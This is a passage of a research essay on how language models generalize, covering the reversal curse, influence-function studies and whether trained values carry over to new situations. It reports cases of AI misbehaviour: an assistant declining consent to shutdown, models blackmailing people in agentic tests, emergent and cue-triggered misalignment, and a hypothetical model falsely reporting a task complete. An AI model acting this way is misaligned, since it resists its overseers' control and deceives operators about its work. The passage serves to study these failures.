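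Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Balesni and colleagues' test on a frontier model from 2026. The 2026 experiments with controlled facts, such as those by Karmim and colleagues and by Shi, used much smaller models. Astra would be particularly informative to test, because shared layers sometimes but not reliably let small models combine facts that appeared only on their own in training.

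Greenblatt's question format would make the test easy to build. Researchers could invent a person, teach the model the age at which that person died, and ask for the element with that atomic number. A strong model should do well, because the synthetic fact comes first and a natural fact second, an order in which Llama 3 8B already had some success. Researchers could then put the new fact second by inventing a numbered list, such as the order in which fictional towns joined a league, teaching it to the model, and asking which town's number equals Euler's age at death. If Astra could answer that as reliably as it answers the element questions, without any training on combined questions, its progress would extend to facts it had only just learned.

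## Evidence that larger models generalize by meaning

Large models may combine well-known facts better because they have had more practice with those facts, not because they learn each one by meaning. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the models' answers alone, but they can trace an answer back to the training texts that made it likely and check whether those texts share its wording or only its meaning. Grosse and colleagues did this in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, using four models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. Their results are some of the best direct support for the claim that larger models generalize more abstractly, but they also show the same directional limit as the reversal curse.

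### What an influence function estimates

An influence function estimates how much an output would change if developers added one more copy of a given text to the training data. Retraining a large model for every text would take far too much compute, so the method estimates this from the trained model's gradients.

Suppose that training has found the weights θ that minimize the average loss over N texts. Now include an additional text z with a small weight ε:

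θ(ε) = the θ that minimizes (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε · L(z, θ)

At ε = 0, the best weights change with ε at the rate

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient of the whole training loss changes as the weights move. If f is the log-probability of an answer given a prompt, the influence of z on that answer is

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

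The influence is large and positive when the weight changes that help the model predict z also make the answer more likely. The inverse Hessian reduces the effect of weight changes that would make the model much worse at predicting its other training texts. On Grosse and colleagues' scale, an influence of 1 means that one extra copy of z raises the answer's log-probability by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7.

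The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for the largest model it would contain about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. The researchers replaced it with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller ones. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its part of the matrix would have 16 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have 1 million and 16 million. They also left out the attention weights and searched only a fraction of the training text, which was still at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each.

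On models small enough for a comparison, EK-FAC was about as accurate as a much slower standard method. In a simple check where the answer was the rest of a famous quotation, the training texts it rated most influential always contained that passage. The researchers did not test whether its estimates match the effect of adding a text and retraining the model.

### From shared words to shared themes

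In one of the study's examples, an early Anthropic assistant is told that it is about to be shut down and asked whether it consents. It responds that it does not consent and would prefer to continue existing and learning.

For the smallest model, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of words with this exchange but had little or nothing to do with its subject. One described Anglican churches in colonial America that were used to "existing under their own authority", and another discussed a coalition government that had no right to "continue existing". For the largest model, the top texts shared few words with the exchange but had a similar theme. In one, a spaceship's computer named Hal seems lonely and does not want its crew to leave. In another, a man dying of thirst in a desert meets a snake.

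The same change appeared in other tasks. For a word problem about a girl selling clips to her friends, one of the most influential training texts for the smallest model described a legal dispute over the clips that held up an elevator. For the largest model, the two most influential texts were a solution to a trigonometry problem and a calculation of how many friends people have on average. Grosse and colleagues also found no sign that the models copied ordinary answers from particular training texts. They attribute the refusal to shut down to imitation of a kind of character rather than particular sentences.

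These comparisons depend partly on a reader's judgment of whether the texts share a theme. The researchers also set aside texts whose influence came from only a few tokens, since those often looked irrelevant. Size made less difference for simple facts. When the answer was that inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index, even the smallest model's influential texts often contained that information. The growth in abstraction is therefore clearer for themes and methods of reasoning than for single facts, which are what the reversal curse concerns.

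A test with translations is more convincing because it rules out shared wording as the explanation. The researchers took the ten English texts with the most influence on the shutdown exchange, and the ten with the most influence on the statement that water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen. They then translated the exchange and the statement into Korean and Turkish and measured how much the same English texts influenced the translations. The English texts had almost no influence in the smallest model, but their influence grew as the models got larger. One of the examples was a simple fact, but the test covered only two examples and two languages.

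### When the key phrases change places

Grosse and colleagues examined the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington" and noticed that the most influential texts consistently mentioned the first president before Washington's name. To test the effect of word order, they invented the fact that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. They then estimated how much various sentences would raise the probability of "Zorald Pfaff" after a prompt that described the office.

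Rewording the sentence preserved its influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came after the description. Changing the meaning reduced the influence, and removing the name brought it close to zero. Putting the name first also reduced the influence sharply, although the sentence still stated the same fact. The remaining influence seemed to come from the name alone, because deleting the description of the office made no further difference. The results were similar for an invented substance called gleem.

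The same limit appeared in translation. When a prompt asked for an English passage to be translated into Mandarin, the most influential texts mostly put the English before the Mandarin. The researchers report that reversing the order of the languages in these texts cut their influence by at least a factor of ten. In an example from the largest model, influence fell less, from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin text alone had an influence of 0.020. Adding the English therefore raised the influence by 0.096 in the original order and by only 0.010 in the reversed order. The effect of order was consistent across model sizes.

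### How both results can be true

Zhu and colleagues' bilinear model, in which all pairs share one matrix of weights, shows how a model can generalize across wordings but not directions. Suppose that A′ is a paraphrase or translation of prompt A, with embedding a′. A training step on "A then B" changes the score of B after A′ by

η · (a · a′) · ((b − m) · b)

If a has length 1 and a · a′ is 0.9, the paraphrase gets 90 percent of the change that A gets. The change to the reverse score depends on b · a, the similarity between the prompt and its answer. A larger model might represent prompts with the same meaning more alike, which would raise a · a′ but would not bring a prompt closer to its answer. For example, a good model should not represent Tom Cruise and his mother alike, because they are different people.

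Grosse and colleagues attribute the limit to a mismatch between layers, similar to the one to which Wang and Sun later attributed the reversal curse. Training on a sentence that starts with "Zorald Pfaff" changes how the lower layers represent him, but this does not directly help the upper layers produce his name.

Influence estimates describe only small changes around the finished weights. The researchers acknowledge that the method could miss larger reorganizations during training, through which a model might learn to generalize across word orders. Grokking, the late improvement that Wang, Yue and colleagues observed in small models, may be one such reorganization.

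Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) raise broader doubts about the method in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They attribute this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the definition of influence itself, since a change in a model's weights does not always produce a matching change in its behavior. Grosse and colleagues used pre-trained models, so the fine-tuning problem does not apply to their estimates, but the other two do.

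These doubts matter more for the finding about abstraction than for the one about word order, because both Berglund's group and Allen-Zhu and Li found the same directional limit without influence functions, by training models and testing their answers. Researchers could test the abstraction finding just as directly by training models of several sizes on an invented fact in English and then asking about it in Korean. If the influence estimates are right, the larger models should answer more accurately.

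### Learning a rule from its examples

A model can also learn something that no training sentence states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the outputs of 19 simple mathematical functions, such as x + 14. Each function had a random six-letter name, and each example used a few lines of Python to ask for a function's output at one whole number between −99 and 98. The training data never defined any of the functions.

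After fine-tuning, the model could write correct definitions for most of the functions without a chain of thought. In a separate test, it did well even with large constants, as in x + 883. It struggled with functions that both multiply and add. It could also invert functions, finding the input from the output. For f(x) = x + 14, for example, it was trained to produce 19 from 5 but could also work back from 19 to 5.

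The model was much weaker at combining functions, even though the researchers had trained it on such combinations for eight other functions. It beat the baseline by only 6 percent when it had to apply one function to the result of another operation, and by 20 percent when it had to add or subtract functions. The baseline was the probability the model gave to the right answer when the question was about something else.

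Treutlein and colleagues suggest two reasons why success at inverting functions does not contradict the reversal curse. First, their functions follow simple rules, whereas the link between an invented person and a film is arbitrary. Second, the model already knew from pre-training how to invert such rules. Once it has learned that a function adds 14, it can subtract 14 from any output, but there is no general rule for getting from Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Tom Cruise.

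The inversion question contains the function's name, so the model can go from the name to the rule, the direction fine-tuning taught it, and then use the inverse it had already learned. A question that gives the rule and asks for the name is closer to a reversed fact. The models could answer these too, but in a related task about cities the equivalent questions were multiple choice, which lets a model check each listed name in the forward direction.

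Researchers could test this explanation with a function that has no rule. They could assign a different random output to each of the 198 inputs and train a model on this table as they did on x + 14. If the model could produce the outputs but not recover the inputs, its earlier success would have depended on the rule. If it could also invert the random table, the reversal curse would be less general than the experiments with names suggest.

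In the cities task, the researchers gave Paris, Tokyo and three other large cities code names, such as "City 50337", and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on their distances and directions from known cities. The model then gave the real name of a coded city 56 percent of the time. When it had to choose which of five foods was eaten there, with the other four from neighboring countries, it gave the right food an average probability of 57 percent. The food question resembles a two-hop question whose second fact is natural, like those about Scala that Llama 3 8B sometimes answered. The model also did better with famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, it tended to answer Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities.

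GPT-3.5 did worse on these tasks with up to 200 of the examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning on thousands. Models reverse facts better when the facts are in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them, perhaps because a model needs only one sentence to reverse a fact but may need many examples to find a rule or a city. The comparison somewhat favors fine-tuning, because the researchers did not let the model reason in writing about the examples in its prompt.

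GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both models. On three of them, it was no better at the training task, so it seems to have inferred more from what it had learned. The researchers caution that the two models may differ in design and fine-tuning method as well as size. They also did not train GPT-4 on the named functions because of the cost, so the comparison does not show whether a larger model is better at inverting them.

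### Sound and false inferences from one mechanism

A model that goes beyond its training sentences may also infer things that are false. Huang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning five models with 7 to 9 billion weights on facts about invented people. In one version, the training data included each person's city but the language of only a fifth of the people. The models then had to predict the language of everyone else. If Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, a model might infer that Raul, who also lives in Paris, speaks French.

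In the other versions, the two facts had no real connection. The researchers paired cities with the wrong languages, countries with programming languages, professions with colors, and sports with types of music. They had each model rank ten possible answers by probability, and the table gives the average position of the expected one. Zero is the top position, and a random order would average 4.5:

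| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and color | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

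All five models learned the real association almost perfectly from as few as four example people for each pair. Most of them also learned the unconnected ones to some degree. But a chance score of 4.5 is easy to beat, because only five of the ten candidates are the right kind of answer. A model that ranked those five first, in random order, would average 2.0, so scores such as 1.84 are weak evidence that a model learned the association.

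Huang and colleagues trace both kinds of inference to gradient descent's preference for weight matrices with a small nuclear norm, the same bias that makes the identity bridge work. In the simplest case, the scores form a small table:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | r |

Training sets three of the scores to 1 but does not constrain r, the score for Raul speaking French. As with the identity bridge for a single couple, the norm is smallest when r = 1, so the simplest matrix that fits the training data also has Raul speaking French. Replacing "French" with "Java" doesn't change the calculation, so the same bias leads the model to infer that Raul programs in Java.

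The models learned the real association between Paris and French better, probably because it matched what they already knew, but a correct inference of this kind does not show that they understand why people in Paris usually speak French. The false inferences treat a coincidence in a small sample as a general rule, though they may still be reasonable. Every Parisian whose programming language appeared in the training data used Java, so a person with no other information might also guess that Raul does.

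### Which kinds of generalization grow with size

Grosse and colleagues provide the clearest evidence here about size. They compared four models and found that in the larger ones, a training text had more influence on prompts with the same theme or in another language, but still had little influence when the key phrases appeared in the opposite order. Berglund's group likewise found that larger models did no better on reversed facts.

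These results support the claim that, as models grow, more kinds of prompt can lead them to an answer they were already trained to produce. This is narrower than the claim that larger models generalize by meaning. Rewording or translating a question changes only the prompt, while reversing it also requires an answer the model may never have been trained to produce.

The evidence that size helps is weaker for other kinds of generalization. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at inferring a hidden fact from many examples, which suggests that larger models are better at this, but the comparison includes only two models. Huang and colleagues tested models of similar size, so their results can't show whether larger models make fewer false inferences. Newer models are much better at combining natural facts, but this doesn't show that size helps them combine two facts they have just learned.

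## What directional limits imply for trained values

The reversal curse is a reason to doubt that trained values will carry over to new situations, as developers hope. If a model learns values the way it learns facts, it might act on a value only when the prompt resembles the prompts used to train that value.

### From facts to values

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model uses a trained fact mainly when the prompt contains cues like those that came before the fact in training.
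2. Training stores values in the same way as facts.
3. Models in use will face situations that lack the cues that came with a value in training.
4. A trained value may therefore fail to govern what a model does in some of those situations.

This argument is a reconstruction, because none of the studies discussed here states it in this form. The closest is *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which found that fine-tuned models can behave well on ordinary tests but badly when a prompt resembles part of their training data.

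Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) take a position closer to the opposite view in *Teaching Claude Why*, reporting that the right training improved Claude's behavior in situations very unlike the training examples. They agree, however, that gaps in training matter. Their company, Anthropic, had trained Claude 4 to behave safely almost entirely in chat conversations, and they think this is why the model tended to blackmail people in tests where it worked on its own with software tools.

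The first premise holds well for newly taught facts, although in larger models a cue can resemble the training text in meaning rather than wording. The third premise is hard to deny. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the second. One difference between facts and values counts against it. Training has to tie a fact to particular cues, because a model that wrote "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after every prompt would predict text badly. But a tendency such as politeness suits almost any prompt, so training can strengthen it across prompts at the same time.

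Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes a model in both ways. It shifts the model's general tendencies, and it also creates tendencies that depend on features of the training prompts. In simplified form:

tendency in situation s = g + c · m(s)

Here g is the general shift, c is the strength of the cue-dependent part, and m(s) runs from 0, when situation s has none of the training cues, to 1, when it has all of them. For a fact, g is close to zero. The argument applies to a value only to the extent that g is small compared with c.

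### Teaching conduct by description

A developer can teach a value by describing it or by giving examples of it. Descriptions are the closer parallel to facts, because they state facts about how a model behaves. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested teaching by description. They invented seven chatbots, each with its own task, such as answering in German (a chatbot called Pangolin) or getting every question wrong. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, with no examples of their replies, and then asked it to reply as each one.

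The largest GPT-3 performed the right task at most 6 percent of the time when the training text repeated each description 300 times in the same words. The researchers did not consider this a real improvement on the untrained model's 2 percent. With 300 paraphrases of each description instead, accuracy reached 17 percent. When the prompt identified a chatbot only by a phrase such as its maker's name, the model had to combine two descriptions, and the best model scored 9 percent.

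Larger models did better at acting on the descriptions, but stating what a chatbot does was easier than doing it. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions about as well as the test could measure. A model's ability to state a rule is therefore poor evidence that it will follow the rule.

A description can still have a large effect on later training. Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama-1 model to write movie reviews. It earned up to 1 point for a positive review and 10 points for writing in German, which the prompt never mentioned. A model already trained on descriptions of Pangolin, a chatbot that answers in German, soon found the larger reward and wrote in German 88 percent of the time after 500 steps. A model trained on the same text without those descriptions never found it. Afterwards, the first model tended to answer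 in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, set descriptions against examples. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on conversations in which it helped people with broken objects but refused to advise them about injured body parts. They also added statements that it should give advice about certain body parts, which the conversations left out. They measured the effect of the statements as a change in log odds:

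effect = log [P(advice) / P(refusal)] with the statements − log [P(advice) / P(refusal)] without them

The average effect was 0.58 in the direction of the statements. Meinke and Evans compare this to raising the probability of advice from 1 to 3 percent. By the formula, however, an effect of 0.58 multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise 1 percent only to about 1.8 percent. In either case, the model would still nearly always refuse.

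They then tested the effect of model size with profiles of invented teachers. In one version, 80 percent of the European teachers in the examples were male, while separate statements said that almost all teachers in one European country, such as Italy, were women. These and similar statements shifted the log odds by 0.31 in a GPT-3 model with 0.4 billion weights and by 0.52 in the one with 175 billion, a small increase for a model more than 400 times as large.

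The effect weakened but persisted when the prompt named a capital city instead of the country. It also persisted in the largest model when the statements used "men" and "women", so that the answers "Male" and "Female" never appeared beside the country's name. The effect therefore did not come only from matching words. The models had learned something about what the statements meant, but the examples influenced their behavior much more.

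### Documents about good behavior

Two studies from 2026 found much larger effects from documents about how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of such text. Adding more documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores, a measure of bad behavior, from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

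Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. The rate of blackmail in their test fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless.

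Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, investigated when such documents stop working. Midtraining is training on documents between pre-training and fine-tuning. They invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about a charter for choosing crews fairly, which never mentions cost. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples did not show whether the model should follow the charter or minimize cost.

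When the two reasons favored different crews, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. The documents had determined how it interpreted ambiguous examples, as their designers hoped. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with examples of choosing a cheaper crew against the charter, the figure dropped to 13 percent. The two versions of the model were similar in conversation, and both endorsed the charter when asked.

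In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples followed the charter but used only five of its seven clauses. Midtraining on the documents raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples for those two clauses with general descriptions, so part of it came from the examples. The researchers also invented a version of Python with eight new rules, and fine-tuning on four of them made the models follow the other four less often.

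These experiments mostly used a single training run for each condition, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods. Still, the results resemble those on facts. A model used a rule reliably after seeing examples of it in use, but much less reliably after only reading about it. Baines and colleagues also cite work at OpenAI in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when the model later learned to reason, a finding that is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's results.

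### Rules that lose their "not"

Many values are prohibitions, such as not lying. *Negation Neglect* (2026), by Mayne and colleagues, reports that models can fail to learn negations from training text, and Baines and colleagues cite it as an example of documents teaching a model imperfectly. If a model learned "This assistant never deceives its operator" without the "never", the sentence could strengthen the association between the assistant and deception. In that case, a developer would do better to describe what an honest assistant does than to list what it never does.

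Dubiński and colleagues found a related problem with negation in prompts while testing inoculation prompting. In this technique, developers add an instruction to the training examples to make unwanted behavior look requested, which is meant to keep the model from adopting the behavior in general. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

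In nine of ten training runs, this mostly stopped the model from calling itself Hitler when the instruction was absent. With the instruction present, the model called itself Hitler almost every time. It also did so at a substantial rate when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which shares most of the instruction's words but means the opposite. The rates varied widely between runs, and a different training instruction worked as a cue only when the wording was very similar. Even so, the result shows that a model far larger than those used in most experiments on facts can respond to a cue's wording rather than its meaning.

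### Narrow training that spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found learning that looks very unlike the reversal curse. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Betley's team fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The effects of training on one fact about a composer do not spread like this, so the second premise is false if it means that training ties every tendency to narrow cues.

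The spread was uneven, though. GPT-4o gave bad answers 20 percent of the time on ordinary prompts and 65 percent when the prompts evoked coding. Dubiński and colleagues then tested whether good training data would remove the problem. In their tests, the coding cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The table gives the percentage of bad answers from GPT-4o, with the earlier result in the first row:

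| Training data | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with a coding cue |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 20 | 65 |
| 90 percent insecure code, 10 percent good conversations | under 0.4 | 25.0 |
| 20 percent insecure code, 80 percent good conversations | under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 good conversations | near 0 | 0.4 |

In the formula, mixing in good conversations brought g close to zero but left c large. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have concluded that the model was safe. The last row is more encouraging, because later training on good conversations also removed nearly all the bad answers to prompts with the coding cue.

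The cue can also be a topic. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, of which a fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. It then gave no bad answers to ordinary questions, but gave them 8.7 percent of the time when the user felt bored on a fishing trip. The model generalized by meaning, since a fishing trip is not a recipe, but still only to situations that resemble the training data.

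*ContextLift* (2026) reproduces the effect in three fields. After training that included general safety data, models gave bad answers to between 1.9 and 5.6 percent of ordinary prompts. Adding one sentence about the field raised the rate to 18.9 percent for security, 41.9 percent for law and 58.2 percent for medicine. Repeating the safety data did not help, but safety examples set in contexts taken from the harmless part of the training data removed most of the effect. Similarly, training a model on more paraphrases of a fact in the same order does not teach it to reverse the fact.

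How far a tendency spreads also seems to depend on what the model had already learned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a test question before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well it would behave on that question afterwards.

All these experiments on narrow training concern bad tendencies, so they do not show how easily good values would spread. A good value might spread more easily than a bad one because pre-training and earlier fine-tuning already support it, or less easily because keeping to it often makes a task harder.

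### Replies and answers

An optimist can reply that developers teach honesty through many situations in varied forms, so no single order or wording becomes the only cue, as it could for the facts in the reversal-curse experiments. The best evidence for this comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. In the tests, the model itself faced the dilemma instead and could act on it with tools. Training on about 85 million tokens of examples closely modeled on the tests cut the rate of bad behavior to about 1 percent, and training on 3 million tokens of advice reduced it as much.

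Variety alone is not enough, because the value that generalizes may not be the one the developers intended. Training on examples of insecure code changed a model's behavior in a very wide range of situations, which nobody intended. The charter examples fitted two motives equally well. A small amount of further data determined which one the model learned, and even many more examples that fitted both would not have done so.

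Kutasov and colleagues also found that the content of good examples matters more than their number. Bad behavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent after training on about 10,000 examples in which the model resisted temptations like those in the test. It fell to about 3 percent when the answers also explained the ethical reasons for resisting. Even then, training on examples so similar to the test did not improve behavior on a broader set of checks, while training on the advice conversations did.

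Models can recognize reversed facts that they cannot recall. An optimist could argue that acting on a value is more like recognition than recall, since a model choosing between a true and a false report may have both options in front of it. But a multiple-choice question also includes a cue about what to look for. A question about which report is honest mentions honesty, whereas a real task usually just asks for a report.

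A model may therefore state a value when asked but not apply it unasked. It could store what it says about honesty separately from what it does, much as it may store the two directions of a fact. The model that endorsed the charter while hiring the cheaper crew is one example. As another sign of this separation, Kutasov and colleagues report that their models, after training on the constitution, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, so even the name was a cue for its training.

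Recall of a constitution and behavior are only partly separate. Kutasov and colleagues trained experimental models on constitution documents, and the models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. But some models had trained more than others, and the extra training could have improved both recall and behavior without one causing the other.

A final reply is that models can reason in writing. A model that cannot combine two new facts internally can often do so by writing down the first. Similarly, a model that writes "this report would mislead the operator" has put the value into its own context. Training on written reasoning can also help. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers. When later given the training instruction, the model answered unrelated questions badly 6.3 percent of the time if the reasoning had been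 removed from the training data, and 3.1 percent if it had been kept. The reasoning gave the model a harmless explanation for the wrong answers, which was that the user wanted them.

Written reasoning helps only if the model recalls the value while reasoning, and even that may not be enough. Baines and colleagues examined the reasoning of a Gemma 4 model trained on the charter. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word, used it to narrow the list of crews, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. They could not tell whether it had failed to recall some of the rules or disregarded them. In Kutasov and colleagues' blackmail test, a typical model noted that its plan could count as blackmail but went ahead because it gave its assigned goal more weight.

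These last cases show a limit of comparing values to facts. A model can use a fact as soon as it retrieves it, but a value affects what the model does only if the model also gives it priority over its other aims. The reversal curse and the two-hop failures are retrieval failures, so they can explain why a model never considers honesty, but not why it considers honesty and decides against it. They also can't show how often either happens, because a real situation usually contains many cues at once.

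### An example about deception

Suppose developers fine-tune a model to answer "No" to many wordings of the question "Would you deceive your operator?" The operator is the person or company that deploys the model. The model then has to copy customer records to a new database and file a report. A few records go missing, but the model can close the task only by ticking a box marked "all records copied". Ticking it would be deceptive, but nothing in the task mentions honesty or deception.

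To apply what it learned, the model has to take two steps, as in a two-hop question: from the situation to the idea of deception, and from there to the answer "No". Pre-training should have prepared the model for the first step, since stories and news reports describe many false reports. The second step depends on the new training. This arrangement is the harder one for facts, because small models failed when the second fact had appeared only on its own. The fine-tuning trained the model to say "No" after the word "deceive", but not to notice deception in a task.

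Someone who accepts the argument from facts to values would therefore expect the fine-tuning to make the model more honest when a task mentions deception, but to have little effect otherwise. An optimist would expect the answers to strengthen the general character of an honest assistant, much as insecure code strengthened a bad character, and so to make honest reports more common whether or not the task mentions deception. In the formula, the training would mainly change c on the first view and g on the second.

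Researchers could compare these predictions by giving the model two versions of many such tasks, one of which adds the sentence "The operator does not want to be deceived". Let N be the percentage of honest reports with this sentence and U the percentage without it, and let 0 and 1 mark the results before and after fine-tuning. The share of the improvement that carries over to tasks that never name deception is

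transfer = (U₁ − U₀) / (N₁ − N₀)

If N rose from 70 to 95 percent and U from 60 to 62, the transfer would be 2/25, or 0.08, which would support the argument. A value near 1 would support the optimist's view. The tasks would have to elicit false reports fairly often at first, or there would be no improvement to measure.

The test would need two controls. A second model, fine-tuned to answer "No" to questions unrelated to honesty, would show whether any change came only from learning to refuse. The researchers should also ask a fresh copy of the model whether ticking the box would deceive the operator. If it could not answer correctly, its failure on the test would reflect a lack of understanding and would not show whether the value had carried over.

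A third model could be trained on advice conversations like Anthropic's, in which the answer explains why an act would be dishonest, but none of the conversations would involve databases or reports. If this model became more honest in tasks that never name deception and the first model did not, the first model's failure would be due to teaching the value through a single question. Trained values could then still apply in new situations if the model had practiced getting from a situation to the value. Anthropic's results make this outcome plausible, although its tests did not isolate deception or compare the advice with one-word answers.

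Finally, the researchers could let the model reason in writing and, in half of the runs, insert the sentence "This report would tell the operator that no records are missing, which is false." If the sentence made honest reports much more common, the model had probably failed to recall the value, as it might fail to recall a bridge entity. If the model still ticked the box, the cause would be a competing aim, which better recall would not correct.
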